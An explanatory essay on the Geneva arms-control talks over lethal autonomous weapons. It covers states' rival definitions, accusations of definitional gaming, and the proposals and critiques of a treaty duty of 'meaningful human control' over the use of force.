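# Regulating autonomous weapons by required human control instead of by definition

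## Why states could not agree what an autonomous weapon is

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Diplomats often call it a "lethal autonomous weapon system", or LAWS. States have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss whether such weapons need their own rules, and for most of that time they could not agree which weapons the rules would cover. *What are LAWS?*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), notes that there is no commonly agreed definition, and states may still change the working definition that the talks produced in 2026. Campaigners and some governments proposed starting instead with a duty on people to keep control over the use of force, whatever the weapon is called.

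### How the weapon works

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, sets out the steps of an autonomous strike in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A person activates the weapon. Its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape or an electromagnetic signal. Software or a simpler mechanism compares the reading with a "target profile", a general description of the kind of target, such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. If the two match, the weapon strikes. The user has chosen a kind of target but not the particular object, and will probably not know in advance exactly when or where the weapon will strike.

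The Israeli Harpy is an old and fairly simple example of a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area and dives on a target when one appears. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences, and if a radar there starts transmitting a signal that matches its target profile, the Harpy dives on the radar. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, calls it probably the best example of an existing weapon that selects and engages targets without human supervision. Later loitering munitions can attack much more than radars. According to a post on the ICRC's blog (2023), manufacturers have designed some for use against people, and armed forces have fielded them in populated areas.

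Military planners divide an attack into steps: finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, selecting it and engaging it. Machines already do some of this work in many weapons that nobody would call autonomous. A drone that flies between waypoints by satellite navigation, for example, does a little of the finding. States in Geneva are arguing about selecting a target and applying force to it, which the ICRC calls the critical functions. The ICRC considers a weapon autonomous if it performs both without a person, even if its technology is crude. Landmines qualify, and so do the close-in guns on warships that shoot down incoming missiles. A weapon can qualify without artificial intelligence, although AI widens the range of targets that a machine can be set to recognise.

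### The law on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already governs all these weapons. Three of its rules recur in the debate, and the radar-hunting munition can illustrate all three.

Distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. An army's air-defence radar is a military objective but a civilian airport's radar ordinarily is not, so a crew may not launch a munition that would dive on either without telling them apart. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If the enemy parks a minor radar beside a full hospital, the radar is still a lawful target, but the likely deaths in the hospital may make the strike unlawful. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target, limit civilian harm and call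 off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If refugees stop beside the radar after launch, the crew must cancel the strike if it can. The ICRC adds that if another weapon exists that would let the crew intervene, they may be obliged to use it instead.

A pilot applies these rules to one target at one moment. The user of an autonomous weapon has to apply them before activation, to every strike it might carry out anywhere in its area while it is active. The ICRC concludes that this is possible only under strict limits on the targets and on the area and time of operation. Radars are about the easiest case, since a military radar is a military objective by its nature and stays one. Trucks are much harder, because a weapon built to recognise utility trucks borrowed by enemy soldiers could just as easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

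Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires each party that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer of the radar hunter would want to know how reliably its seeker distinguishes military signals from civilian ones, and would have to review the weapon again if an update changed how it selects targets. Each state conducts its own reviews and need not publish the results. In 2017 Finland, Israel, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States held that such reviews were the best way to deal with autonomous weapons. If that were so, an international definition would be much less urgent. The ICRC considers the reviews essential but insufficient, partly because states interpret the limits in existing law differently.

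The British organisation Article 36, a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, takes its name from this provision. In a paper for the Geneva talks, Article 36 (2017) suggested that stronger national reviews could help carry out a future international commitment to human control.

### Geneva and the consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts weapons which cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. It works through protocols on particular weapons, such as a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind. France initiated the first informal meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014, which 87 states attended; 95 attended the third, in April 2016. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016), an essay by a participant, says that patience was running out by the third meeting, and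 that the meeting's main result was a recommendation to set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The group began work in 2017.

The CCW decides by consensus, so one party can hold up all the others. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* describes how Russia withheld its agreement in 2023 and the parties had to hold their meeting informally. The expert group works under the same rule. In a 2025 session transcribed by the United Nations, the chair read out the group's current mandate, which is to formulate "by consensus" a set of elements of an instrument, without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it will be.

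Definitions carry unusual weight in the CCW because it works by consensus. In most bodies, a state that dislikes a proposed rule can be outvoted, but in the CCW it can block the rule by declining to agree on what it covers. *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (Acheson, 2017), an account of the group's first session, points to a deadlock of this kind. Israel thought it "too early" to define the weapons, while the United Kingdom thought it too early to ban them before they were defined. Each position is reasonable on its own, but together they block both a definition and a ban.

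### One munition under rival definitions

A Harpy-type munition is launched at enemy radars, and no operator supervises it afterwards. Whether it counts as an autonomous weapon depends on whose definition one uses.

Some definitions depend only on what the machine does. For the ICRC, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after activation, which includes the radar-hunting munition. The United States had used a similar definition since 2012, when a Defense Department directive counted a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it could select and attack targets without further input from its operator. Switzerland proposed a still wider definition, quoted in *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, a brief from the Danish Institute for International Studies. It covers systems that can carry out tasks governed by IHL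 "in partial or full replacement of a human", notably in the targeting cycle, so it also includes the munition. Switzerland meant the category to be broad and did not claim that everything in it was unacceptable. According to Acheson (2016), in *What we talk about when we talk about autonomous weapons*, the Swiss delegation thought it premature to say which systems were unacceptable.

For years the United Kingdom's Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing a course of action from several alternatives without depending on human oversight. A system that followed a fixed set of rules, and whose output was therefore predictable, was only "automated". The radar hunter fails the test for autonomy because it matches a signal and dives, without understanding why its commander wants the air defences gone or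 being able to decide to jam them instead. The British government therefore held that LAWS "do not, and may never, exist", and that the talks should leave out existing highly automated weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Keeping Control* (2021). Wyatt, in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, objects that the test comes close to requiring general artificial intelligence and so misses the weapons that states are really developing. The ministry has since withdrawn *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, the doctrine publication that contained the definition. A House of Lords committee urged the government in December 2023 to adopt an operational definition, according to UK Defence Journal's *Government cautioned over use of AI in warfare*, but Computer Weekly found the government still reluctant.

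France's earlier position covered only fully autonomous weapons, which it said did not yet exist. In 2016 it described LAWS as mobile systems that adapt to their environment, select a target and fire lethal munitions without human validation, and have no communication or control link with the chain of command. They would also be able to learn, which would make them somewhat unpredictable. The radar-hunting Harpy meets more of this description than it did of the British test, because it moves and selects its target, and nobody validates the strike. But it does not learn, it already exists, and France distinguished automatic weapons from autonomous ones. French officials concluded that one "cannot ban something that does not exist", a statement that Stop Killer Robots (2018) quoted back to them in a letter.

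France later changed its position. Its *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021) separates "fully" autonomous weapons, which can set their own objectives or change their mission without human validation, from "partially" autonomous ones, to which a commander assigns critical functions within a set framework. States would renounce fully autonomous weapons and regulate partially autonomous ones. The radar hunter now fits fairly well in the "partially" autonomous category, so it would face some rules but no ban. This is not certain, because the paper also excludes "automated systems" without explaining where automation stops. Article 36 called the "fully" autonomous category a "fantastical and unhelpful basis for boundary definition", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 2*.

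So the same object, used in the same way, is an autonomous weapon to the ICRC and Switzerland but was not one to the United Kingdom, or to France until at least 2021.

### Definitional gaming and sincere disagreement

If states banned autonomous weapons but let each government apply its own definition, a government using the ICRC's wording would have to scrap its radar-hunting munitions, while one using the old British wording could sign the same treaty and keep the same munitions without breaking it. Definitional gaming is choosing a definition in order to keep one's own weapons outside the rules. A state can even look generous by offering to ban a class that contains no weapons, although it gives up very little.

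Several writers suspect that some states have used definitions to serve their own interests. Acheson, writing from the 2016 meeting for the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, thought that some states wished to "define away" autonomous weapons while pursuing the technology. Wyatt sees a clear political and strategic incentive for states to frame autonomy differently, and mentions China, which endorsed a ban in 2018 but described the banned weapon so narrowly that anything with an off switch would fall outside it. Sauer recalls early attempts to classify ship-defence guns such as the American Phalanx as "automatic" to keep them out of the debate. He finds no agreed technical line between "automatic" and "autonomous", which engineers often use interchangeably. He also thinks that some of those who lamented the lack of a definition did so to justify delay.

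These are outsiders' readings of what delegations wanted, and the definitions alone cannot confirm them, because a government could arrive at any of the narrow ones honestly. Sauer, for example, favours binding regulation, yet he holds that using guns such as Phalanx to shoot down incoming munitions raises no humanitarian concern and protects soldiers' lives. A delegation that wanted such guns left out may have thought the same. France said it worried that a loose definition would group future weapons with ones already in service, and that delegations would misunderstand each other. It also had a military reason to doubt full autonomy, because commanders need to know what their weapons are doing and a weapon with no link to them would be useless. Brazil, which supported a binding treaty, pointed out in 2016 that states had decades of experience with the weapons they had previously banned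 but none with autonomous weapons.

A state's wish to define autonomy before negotiating is also weak evidence about its sincerity. When China told the 2016 meeting that "first, we must know what autonomy means", some campaigners heard an excuse, though it is reasonable to want to know what a treaty covers before negotiating it. But *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* observes that states usually settle the definitions in disarmament treaties near the end of negotiations, and Egypt reminded the expert group in 2017 that states had begun to address blinding lasers without a definition.

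Autonomous weapons would also be hard to define even if every delegation acted in good faith. An inspector can pick up and count landmines, but autonomy is something a weapon does, and it is mostly a matter of software. A Reaper drone with a remote pilot and one that chose its own targets could look identical on the runway. Sauer therefore argues that the attempt to define LAWS was misconceived from the start, because almost any weapon can acquire autonomous functions and nobody can tell from the outside how far a given one still depends on a person.

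## The case for a duty of human control, and how it spread

In April 2013, a year before the first Geneva meeting, Article 36 had proposed that governments start instead by stating what people must do in every attack. It called this required role "meaningful human control". Over the next decade other campaigners, academics, the ICRC and several governments took up the idea, though they did not always mean the same thing by it.

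### What Article 36 asked for in 2013

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) replied to two British statements that were hard to reconcile. In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data without human approval, and that this would be "entirely legal" provided that the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles and satisfied the rules of engagement.

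Both statements can be true only if "human control" means very little. Article 36 pointed out that somebody sets some of the limits on the mission even with a fully autonomous weapon, so a minister could promise human control over every weapon without ruling any out. This is the reason for the word "meaningful". In a later briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) explained that control had to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them to.

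In its 2013 paper, Article 36 asked the government to commit itself to meaningful human control over individual attacks and explain what that involved, to strengthen its existing promise not to develop weapons that could attack without such control, and to recognise that a treaty was needed to prohibit them. A Foreign Office minister, Alistair Burt, had just told parliament that existing law was sufficient. Article 36 replied that if the government thought existing law already ruled out fully autonomous weapons, it should support a treaty making that explicit, and if it thought existing law allowed them, there was all the more reason to want a treaty.

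Article 36 wanted human control over individual attacks, so approving a launch would not be enough if a drone then hunted over a province for a day and struck six convoys, even though the commander would have controlled all of this in a loose sense. It accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks, because each one needs someone to consider the target, the surroundings and the likely effects at the time. The paper also outlined a role for the person in charge, who would need information about the target and the area, begin the attack with a deliberate act, and be accountable for the result.

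Article 36 began from the human role partly because of how it understood the law. The ministry had written that proportionality and distinction would be "difficult for a machine to solve", which suggests that a good enough machine might one day solve them. Article 36 thought this naive. In its view, nobody can state the point at which expected civilian deaths become excessive compared with a military advantage, and the law leaves that to the moral judgement of individuals. The law develops as people argue over each other's judgements, and its force comes partly from people choosing to comply when they could do otherwise. Having machines make these decisions would change the nature of the law, however good the software was.

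This argument depends on a particular view of what the laws of war are for, not on a forecast of what machines will be able to do, so a better machine would not refute it. Someone who thinks those laws exist to limit suffering could accept the description and still prefer a machine that killed fewer civilians.

The other reason was practical. Ship-mounted guns that shoot down missiles, and "sensor-fuzed" munitions that detect a target before they fire, were already in service. Their defenders argued that operators could use them lawfully because they understood what would trigger the sensor and controlled where or for how long it was active. Article 36 took this seriously as an account of how a person can control a weapon that picks its own target. But the British doctrine gave no guidance on how narrow the target description or the area had to be, and without it, Article 36 expected control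 to weaken gradually. It therefore wanted a "robust definition of meaningful human control" at the centre of any effort to ban the weapons, with states defining the control instead of the machine.

### Three ways to write the duty

As the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people were dropping "over individual attacks" from the end. The phrase could then refer to control over a weapon, its critical functions or each attack. UNIDIR thought that any of these might be valid, but that speakers needed to make clear which they meant.

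Proposals also differ in the role they give human control in a treaty. It can be a criterion in the definition of the weapon, a general duty covering all use of force, or a condition for using a defined class of weapons.

In a briefing for the April 2018 session in Geneva, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) made human control part of the definition: a weapon should count as a lethal autonomous weapon system if it "identifies, selects and employs force against targets without meaningful human control." A treaty clause based on this definition might read, "An autonomous weapon is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control. No state party shall develop, produce or use one." This clause would ban the radar-hunting munition of the previous section unless choosing the area, the hours and the radar signature gives its crew meaningful control, in which case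 the munition would not count as an autonomous weapon.

An obvious objection is that this is circular. Campaigners oppose autonomous weapons because nobody controls them, but they also define autonomous weapons as those that nobody controls, which makes their complaint true by definition. The definition therefore doesn't help a delegate work out which weapons lack meaningful control.

The circularity objection holds only if meaningful human control can't be described except as what autonomous weapons lack. States can answer it by describing control separately. A law against unlicensed driving, for example, defines the offence by the absence of a licence, but it isn't circular because other rules set out who can have a licence. Article 36 began to supply such rules for control in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017). It suggested that reviewers ask, for example, what other objects might match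 the weapon's target profile and whether a commander can switch the weapon off after activating it. A reviewer can answer both questions without deciding whether the weapon is autonomous. Article 36 also conceded that "meaningful human control" was so far a "placeholder" whose limits still had to be worked out. The definition therefore has little content until someone writes the tests for control.

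A control test inside the definition has a worse problem in practice, because a government that considers its own control meaningful will conclude that it has no autonomous weapons and so no further obligations under the treaty. That is close to the old British position that such weapons did not exist. Article 36 still saw a tactical advantage in the narrow usage. If "LAWS" refers only to unacceptable weapons, then the title of the Geneva talks implies that they are about weapons to be banned. Article 36 called the choice of terms a political question, and thought the line around the unacceptable weapons might be the same whichever usage was chosen.

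A general duty of human control does not depend on a definition of the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2019), speaking in Geneva for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said that a treaty should enshrine the principle that states maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. The campaign's *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) made this the first of three core obligations. A sample clause would be: "Each state party shall maintain meaningful human control over the use of force." The clause is about the people who launch the radar hunter, so it makes no difference whether the weapon is autonomous, automatic or something else. Since the clause refers to force in general, it applies to policing as well as to war. Read literally, it also applies to a gun crew firing at coordinates that a computer picked out, although the gun is not an autonomous weapon by anybody's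 definition. Because the clause is so broad, it gives a commander very little guidance, and the campaign never meant it to stand alone. It was meant to guide the reading of the more specific rules and cover any cases they missed.

A treaty can also define a class of weapons and make human control a condition of using them. The campaign proposed a wide class, covering every weapon that selects and engages targets on the basis of sensor inputs. A sample clause might read, "States parties shall use weapons that select and engage targets on the basis of sensor inputs only under meaningful human control." The radar hunter is clearly in this class, but its crew may use it if they meet the standard, perhaps by limiting how long and where it flies. This version does need a definition of the weapon, but a rough and inclusive one that doesn't separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones.

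The campaign's 2019 paper contains all three versions. It describes fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, adds the general duty, and sets conditions for other sensor-based weapons. Control is its main test, but it also suggests some outright bans, including one on weapons that select people as targets. That ban would apply even if a person controlled the weapon properly, on the grounds that a weapon that recognises people by weight, heat or sound reduces them to data.

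### From the campaign to the conference room

The concern predates the phrase. Scholars from several disciplines founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in 2009 and held its first conference in Berlin the next year, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Autonomy in weapons systems*. Some Article 36 staff belonged to ICRAC, and both organisations helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Article 36 hosted the campaign's launch in London on 23 April 2013 and published its paper on British policy the same day, as it announced in *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). Much the same people therefore developed the idea of a control duty and campaigned for a ban, and they did not see the two as rivals.

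In April 2016, Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign, and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC) sent diplomats a memorandum, *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016). The ICRC brought independent experts together in August 2017 to discuss the ethics of autonomous weapons. In *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) it concluded that people must keep control over weapon systems and the use of force, both to comply with the law and for ethical reasons. ICRAC offered the expert group its own guidelines for the human control of weapons in 2018; they appear in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018).

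After the April 2018 session, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) reported that human control, however qualified, was "firmly at the heart of the debate". The campaign had an interest in saying so, but the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) largely supports the claim. According to the chair's summary, delegations generally viewed human control as a core concept for taking the discussion forward. Many thought that control over the critical functions was necessary for compliance with IHL, while some saw difficulties with the notion. All of them reaffirmed the importance of "human control, supervision, oversight or judgement", though this wording committed them to little because it offered four alternatives.

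Austria, Brazil and Chile seem to have been the first governments to turn the idea into a formal negotiating proposal in the expert group, in August 2018. United Nations records list their working paper, "Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-binding Instrument". The body of the session report describes a proposed mandate to negotiate an instrument "to ensure human control over the critical functions in lethal autonomous weapons systems", but does not name its sponsors. *Crunch Time* (2019), by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation in the campaign, attributes the proposal to the three states and describes the control as "meaningful". According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban*, Brazil later described the aim to other delegations as a legally binding positive obligation.

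This proposal requires that a class of weapons be under human control, and it makes sense only if "lethal autonomous weapons systems" has a wide meaning, like the ICRC's. Under the campaign's definition from that April, a weapon under meaningful human control is not an autonomous weapon, so a duty to control autonomous weapons would be impossible to fulfil. Human Rights Watch did not see a conflict. Speaking for the campaign in April, it had told delegates that a control requirement and a ban were "two sides of the same coin", provided that the control was "truly meaningful" (Human Rights Watch, 2018). In August it backed the proposed mandate on the ground that requiring control is effectively the same as prohibiting weapons that lack it. Sauer agrees that the two are closely linked, but thinks they are still different ways of approaching the problem. Negotiators of a ban start by defining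 a category of weapon, while negotiators of a control duty start from how soldiers choose and attack targets and ask which steps a person has to take.

France and Germany proposed a political declaration without legal force as an alternative to a treaty. According to the UN report, it would still have affirmed that human control is necessary in the use of force. So by August 2018, supporters of a treaty and supporters of a declaration both had human control in their texts. PAX lists Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States among the states that thought any concrete measure premature. Acheson had reported in November 2017 that most states favoured a binding instrument, but the consensus rule meant a majority was not enough. The group recommended only that it meet for another ten days in 2019.

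In November 2019 the parties to the CCW adopted eleven guiding principles, which built on ten that the expert group had affirmed the year before. The principle closest to a duty of control is that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", because people cannot transfer accountability to machines. This requires less than a duty of control would, since a commander can be fully responsible for a weapon that nobody could have stopped or steered after launch. The German foreign ministry called the principles a "politically binding regulation". Sauer read the principle on responsibility as already pointing towards a duty of control. He thought consensus on some such duty was within reach, but expected it to produce a declaration or a catalogue of good practice rather than a treaty. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) argued that the principles should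 be put into practice through a treaty built around meaningful human control.

The pandemic and a dispute over procedure then disrupted the talks. Russia did not attend a partly online session in September 2020 and later denied that the session had any official status. According to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Areas of Alignment* (2021), this contributed to the late postponement of that November's annual meeting.

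The most influential new support came from the ICRC, which called for new legally binding rules in May 2021. It based the call on a "loss of human control and judgement in the use of force", its summary of the risk from weapons whose effects their users cannot easily anticipate or limit (ICRC, 2021). It did not treat every weapon inside its broad definition as unacceptable. The ICRC still takes this approach, and wants a ban on autonomous weapons too unpredictable for anyone to understand or explain, along with specific conditions and limits (ICRC, 2026). The loss of control is its reason for having rules, but most of the rules it proposes are more concrete than a duty of "control".

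Chile continued to press for a treaty, now with Mexico. The two states introduced a set of elements in August 2021 and developed it into *Elements for a Legally Binding Instrument* (2022). In a policy published with its defence AI strategy in 2022, some nine years after Article 36's first paper, the British government also agreed that it would be unacceptable for a weapon to find, choose and attack its targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This wording follows the structure of the campaign's own definition, but "context-appropriate" is looser than the campaign's adjective, and "involvement" is much looser than its noun. British members of the campaign, in UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, welcomed the recognition that there was a line but complained of a lack of detail.

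### Why start with people

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), the international lawyer Amoroso and the philosopher of science Tamburrini give perhaps the clearest explanation of why the change of approach helps. They argue that states had spent years on the "recalcitrant definitional problem" of finding the boundary between automation and autonomy. The idea of human control lets states work instead on the normative problem of what kinds and levels of control people ought to have over weapons in general. Two delegations could disagree about whether the newer version of the Harpy, which can circle for nine hours, is autonomous, and still agree that nobody should leave one circling that long over an area where civilians may appear.

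They reach this view by testing the definitions and finding that each one fails. The old British definition postpones the whole subject indefinitely. It also leaves out machine-learning systems, which neither understand intent nor follow rules that someone wrote. Even a weapon that follows fixed rules can surprise its users in a city, because what it does depends on what it encounters there.

The broader American definition avoids these difficulties. But it groups the Harpy with Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, which shoot down incoming rockets and shells and draw hardly any objections in Geneva. The philosopher Robert Sparrow sought a middle way by reserving the word "autonomous" for weapons "sufficiently complex" that some uncertainty remains about what they will attack and why, even when they work perfectly. Amoroso and Tamburrini find this attractive, but point out that states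 would then need to agree on what complexity is and how to measure it.

Amoroso and Tamburrini keep the American definition, but only to pick out the weapons worth asking about. They then use the question of human control to separate the troubling ones from the rest. They predict that negotiators are more likely to succeed with this question than with the old question of definition, though the record up to 2021 gave that prediction only modest support. States had agreed that people remain responsible for the use of force, but Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge that this is "exactly where the international consensus stops".

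A duty of human control is also harder to escape by renaming or redesigning a weapon. Article 36's 2017 paper described an armed drone that a pilot controls directly until its owners connect it to a separate computer that tells it what to attack. The aircraft and its name stay the same, and the computer may be in another country. If a treaty listed autonomous weapons, states would have to update the list to cover the change, whereas a duty of control would require the owners to check again whether a person still controlled the drone's attacks. The campaign called this "future-proofing", since the drafters do not have to predict what engineers will build.

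Supporters similarly argue that a control duty can cover weapons already in service without banning them. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, who prepared the campaign's treaty elements, addressed this in a companion question-and-answer paper (Docherty (2020)). The proposed treaty would apply to Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun because both rely on sensors to select and engage targets. But they work within tight limits, in fairly controlled surroundings, against munitions rather than people, and a person can override them. Docherty concluded that they "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control" and that the treaty would probably not restrict them. If she is right, the owner of a Phalanx has much less to gain from insisting that it is "automatic". Her conclusion is tentative, however, because she left it to the negotiating states to settle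 how existing weapons fit in.

Sauer's examples show why supporters would rather examine how a weapon is used than what type it is. In his view, a frigate's crew still has control when it lets the ship's defences fire by themselves for a short time, at sea, and only at incoming anti-ship missiles. But if a tank with an AI-assisted gun is in a city, a person who understands the situation would have to trigger every shell. A definition based on what the machine can do might well treat both weapons alike.

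Supporters also think that states can agree that people must keep control before they agree on how much is enough. The campaign said in 2018 that delegations' differences over the meaning of control were best settled while negotiating a treaty. Amoroso and Tamburrini think the phrase has a useful "constructive ambiguity" and is easy for governments with little technical knowledge to understand. Docherty answers the complaint that it is too abstract for a treaty by arguing that international law contains many such standards. For example, commanders may be criminally liable for the acts of subordinates under their "effective command and control", and courts and governments have had to work out over time what that means. She adds that the treaties on landmines and on chemical and biological weapons already forbid weapons that people cannot control after laying or releasing them, although the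 treaties do not use the term. Sauer defends human dignity, another disputed concept, in a similar way. The law defines civilians only by what they are not, and proportionality cannot be put into numbers, but Sauer points out that armies still apply both concepts.

These precedents show that a vague standard can work, but courts and military lawyers made the older standards precise over years of cases. Weapon reviews are mostly secret, so a standard of control might not build up a similar body of cases, or outsiders might not be able to read them. Ambiguous wording can make it easier for states to sign an agreement, but it can also leave them room to disagree later about what the agreement requires.

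The last argument is that a control duty shifts the burden of proof from critics to governments. Under a ban on a defined class, a critic has to show that a particular weapon fits the description, usually without access to its software. A control duty instead requires the government to be able to show what its own people do and know when they use the weapon. Article 36 was already pressing this point in 2013. Britain reviewed the legality of its new weapons, and ministers had said that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 reasoned that if a weapon needed human control to pass the review, the reviewers must have some standard for it, and if the government could not describe that standard, it was hard to see how the reviews could be working. But Britain published neither its reviews nor its rules of engagement. A duty to show control achieves little if nobody outside the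 government can check it, so the campaign's 2019 elements included reporting requirements and some means of verification.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would place the burden on governments more firmly. Their rule sets a high level of human control over selecting and engaging targets as the default for every weapon. A state that wanted to use a weapon with less control would need an international consensus agreement covering that weapon and that use. Iron Dome would presumably get one. Any one state could block an exemption, as any one state can now block a ban in the CCW. But states would first have to adopt the default, which would also require consensus if they did it in the CCW.

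## The case that "control" only repeats the dispute over definitions

Amoroso and Tamburrini expected states to agree more easily on human control than on the meaning of autonomy. Sceptics think states have only exchanged one undefined word for another. A government that could define "autonomous" to exclude its own weapons can presumably also interpret "control" so that all of them comply. Some who describe this problem would still keep the phrase "meaningful human control", and those who would drop it propose different replacements.

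### One phrase, many readings

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, the American lawyer Rebecca Crootof (2016) imagined three states that all support the phrase. State X thinks an informed person must approve every action the weapon takes. State Y thinks it is enough that an operator can watch the weapon and veto what it does. State Z thinks the original programming is enough. If all three owned radar-hunting Harpys, State X would have to scrap them, State Y would need a version with a link that let an operator call off the dive, and State Z could keep its Harpys unchanged. Crootof cites an account of the 2014 Geneva meeting in which an American delegate expressed a view similar to State Z's, implying that people would of course control autonomous weapons because they are responsible for programming them.

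By 2016 several organisations had published lists of what control requires. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked for informed decisions, sufficient information about the target and the weapon, and proper testing and training. Crootof thought such lists made the debate more productive, but expected states to keep arguing, now about what counted as "sufficient" or "proper". The lists also did not specify whose control mattered. One commander writes the rules of engagement, another orders the attack and a soldier carries it out, and each controls something different.

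Crootof would keep the phrase but make the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions a minimum that any reading of it must meet. She worried about overly strict readings. ICRAC had asked for "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a way to call off the attack quickly. CNAS replied that armies have lacked a perfect view of the target area since at least the catapult, and that nobody can recall a rock after throwing it. A commander who took ICRAC's conditions literally might send a piloted bomber instead of a precision-guided missile and kill more civilians. Crootof's minimum rules that out, but it does little about State Z, whose loose reading leaves existing law unchanged.

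*Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept* (Kakko, 2022), a paper for the Finnish organisation SaferGlobe, describes a "terminological deadlock" in Geneva. It reproduces a table from the 2018 UN report that collected the delegations' wording: four verbs such as "ensuring", six qualifiers from "substantive" to "minimum indispensable extent of", the word "human", and eight nouns from "participation" to "decision". These can be combined into 192 phrases. Kakko thinks the rival terms mean essentially the same thing, since all refer to the person's role. This seems to overstate their similarity, because a sailor can supervise a Phalanx gun without deciding on any of its shots.

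Kakko proposes that states get past the deadlock by accepting "meaningful human control" and starting to work out what it requires. The word "meaningful" does exclude some cases. Kakko imagines a person in a box with a screen and two buttons, who can only accept or reject the machine's suggestions and has no other information. That person has some control, but hardly anyone would call it meaningful. Crootof likewise thinks that the extremes are clear and that the wide area between them is the difficult part.

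In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an opinion article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Holland Michel (2026) accepts "human" and "control" but objects to "meaningful". He calls the word a major cause of the stalemate, along with a wider dysfunction in multilateral diplomacy. Some people take it to require a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer who writes targeting code months earlier exercises a degree of control. He also finds the term too passive, because a unit could have an off switch, a trained operator and an accountable commander without anyone having to pay attention.

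Holland Michel proposes "mindful" human control, in which the user is present, undistracted and aware of their biases and tiredness. The weapon's interface might, for example, make the user check other sources for civilians near the target before approving an attack. He concedes that it may be too late to change the term, but suggests that investigators could at least use mindfulness as a standard when reviewing a harmful strike.

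His complaint about passivity is a good one, but mindfulness, his replacement, would probably be harder to apply. He calls it measurable without proposing a measure, and an inspector can check for an off switch more easily than for a state of mind. He also writes that nobody can rush a mindful act, which leaves it unclear what a crew should do when a missile is seconds from hitting their ship.

His diagnosis is doubtful too, because "control" is not as uncontroversial as he suggests. A month before his article appeared, American delegates in Geneva rejected the term "human control" altogether and asked for "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a blog post from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war institute. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* gives further reasons for the slow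 progress, including distrust between states and a debate reduced to whether to negotiate a binding treaty, and a better adjective would not remove either of these.

### Whose control

The Dutch lawyer Merel Ekelhof thinks people in the debate have been looking for control in the wrong place. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, she describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a night of thick cloud and heavy rain. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot receives its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommendation of which bombs to use. The pilot flies within range and presses the release when the computer suggests it. The bomb then steers itself to the coordinates by satellite. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse the law.

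Nobody calls an F-16 an autonomous weapon, yet its pilot is in much the same position as Kakko's person in the box. Either air forces have been bombing without meaningful human control for years, or people outside the cockpit exercise that control. Ekelhof prefers the second answer and would look for "distributed control", shared among everyone who sets objectives, approves targets, estimates harm and imposes restrictions. "Meaningful human control" could still be the minimum standard for acceptable conduct, but it would apply to the whole organisation.

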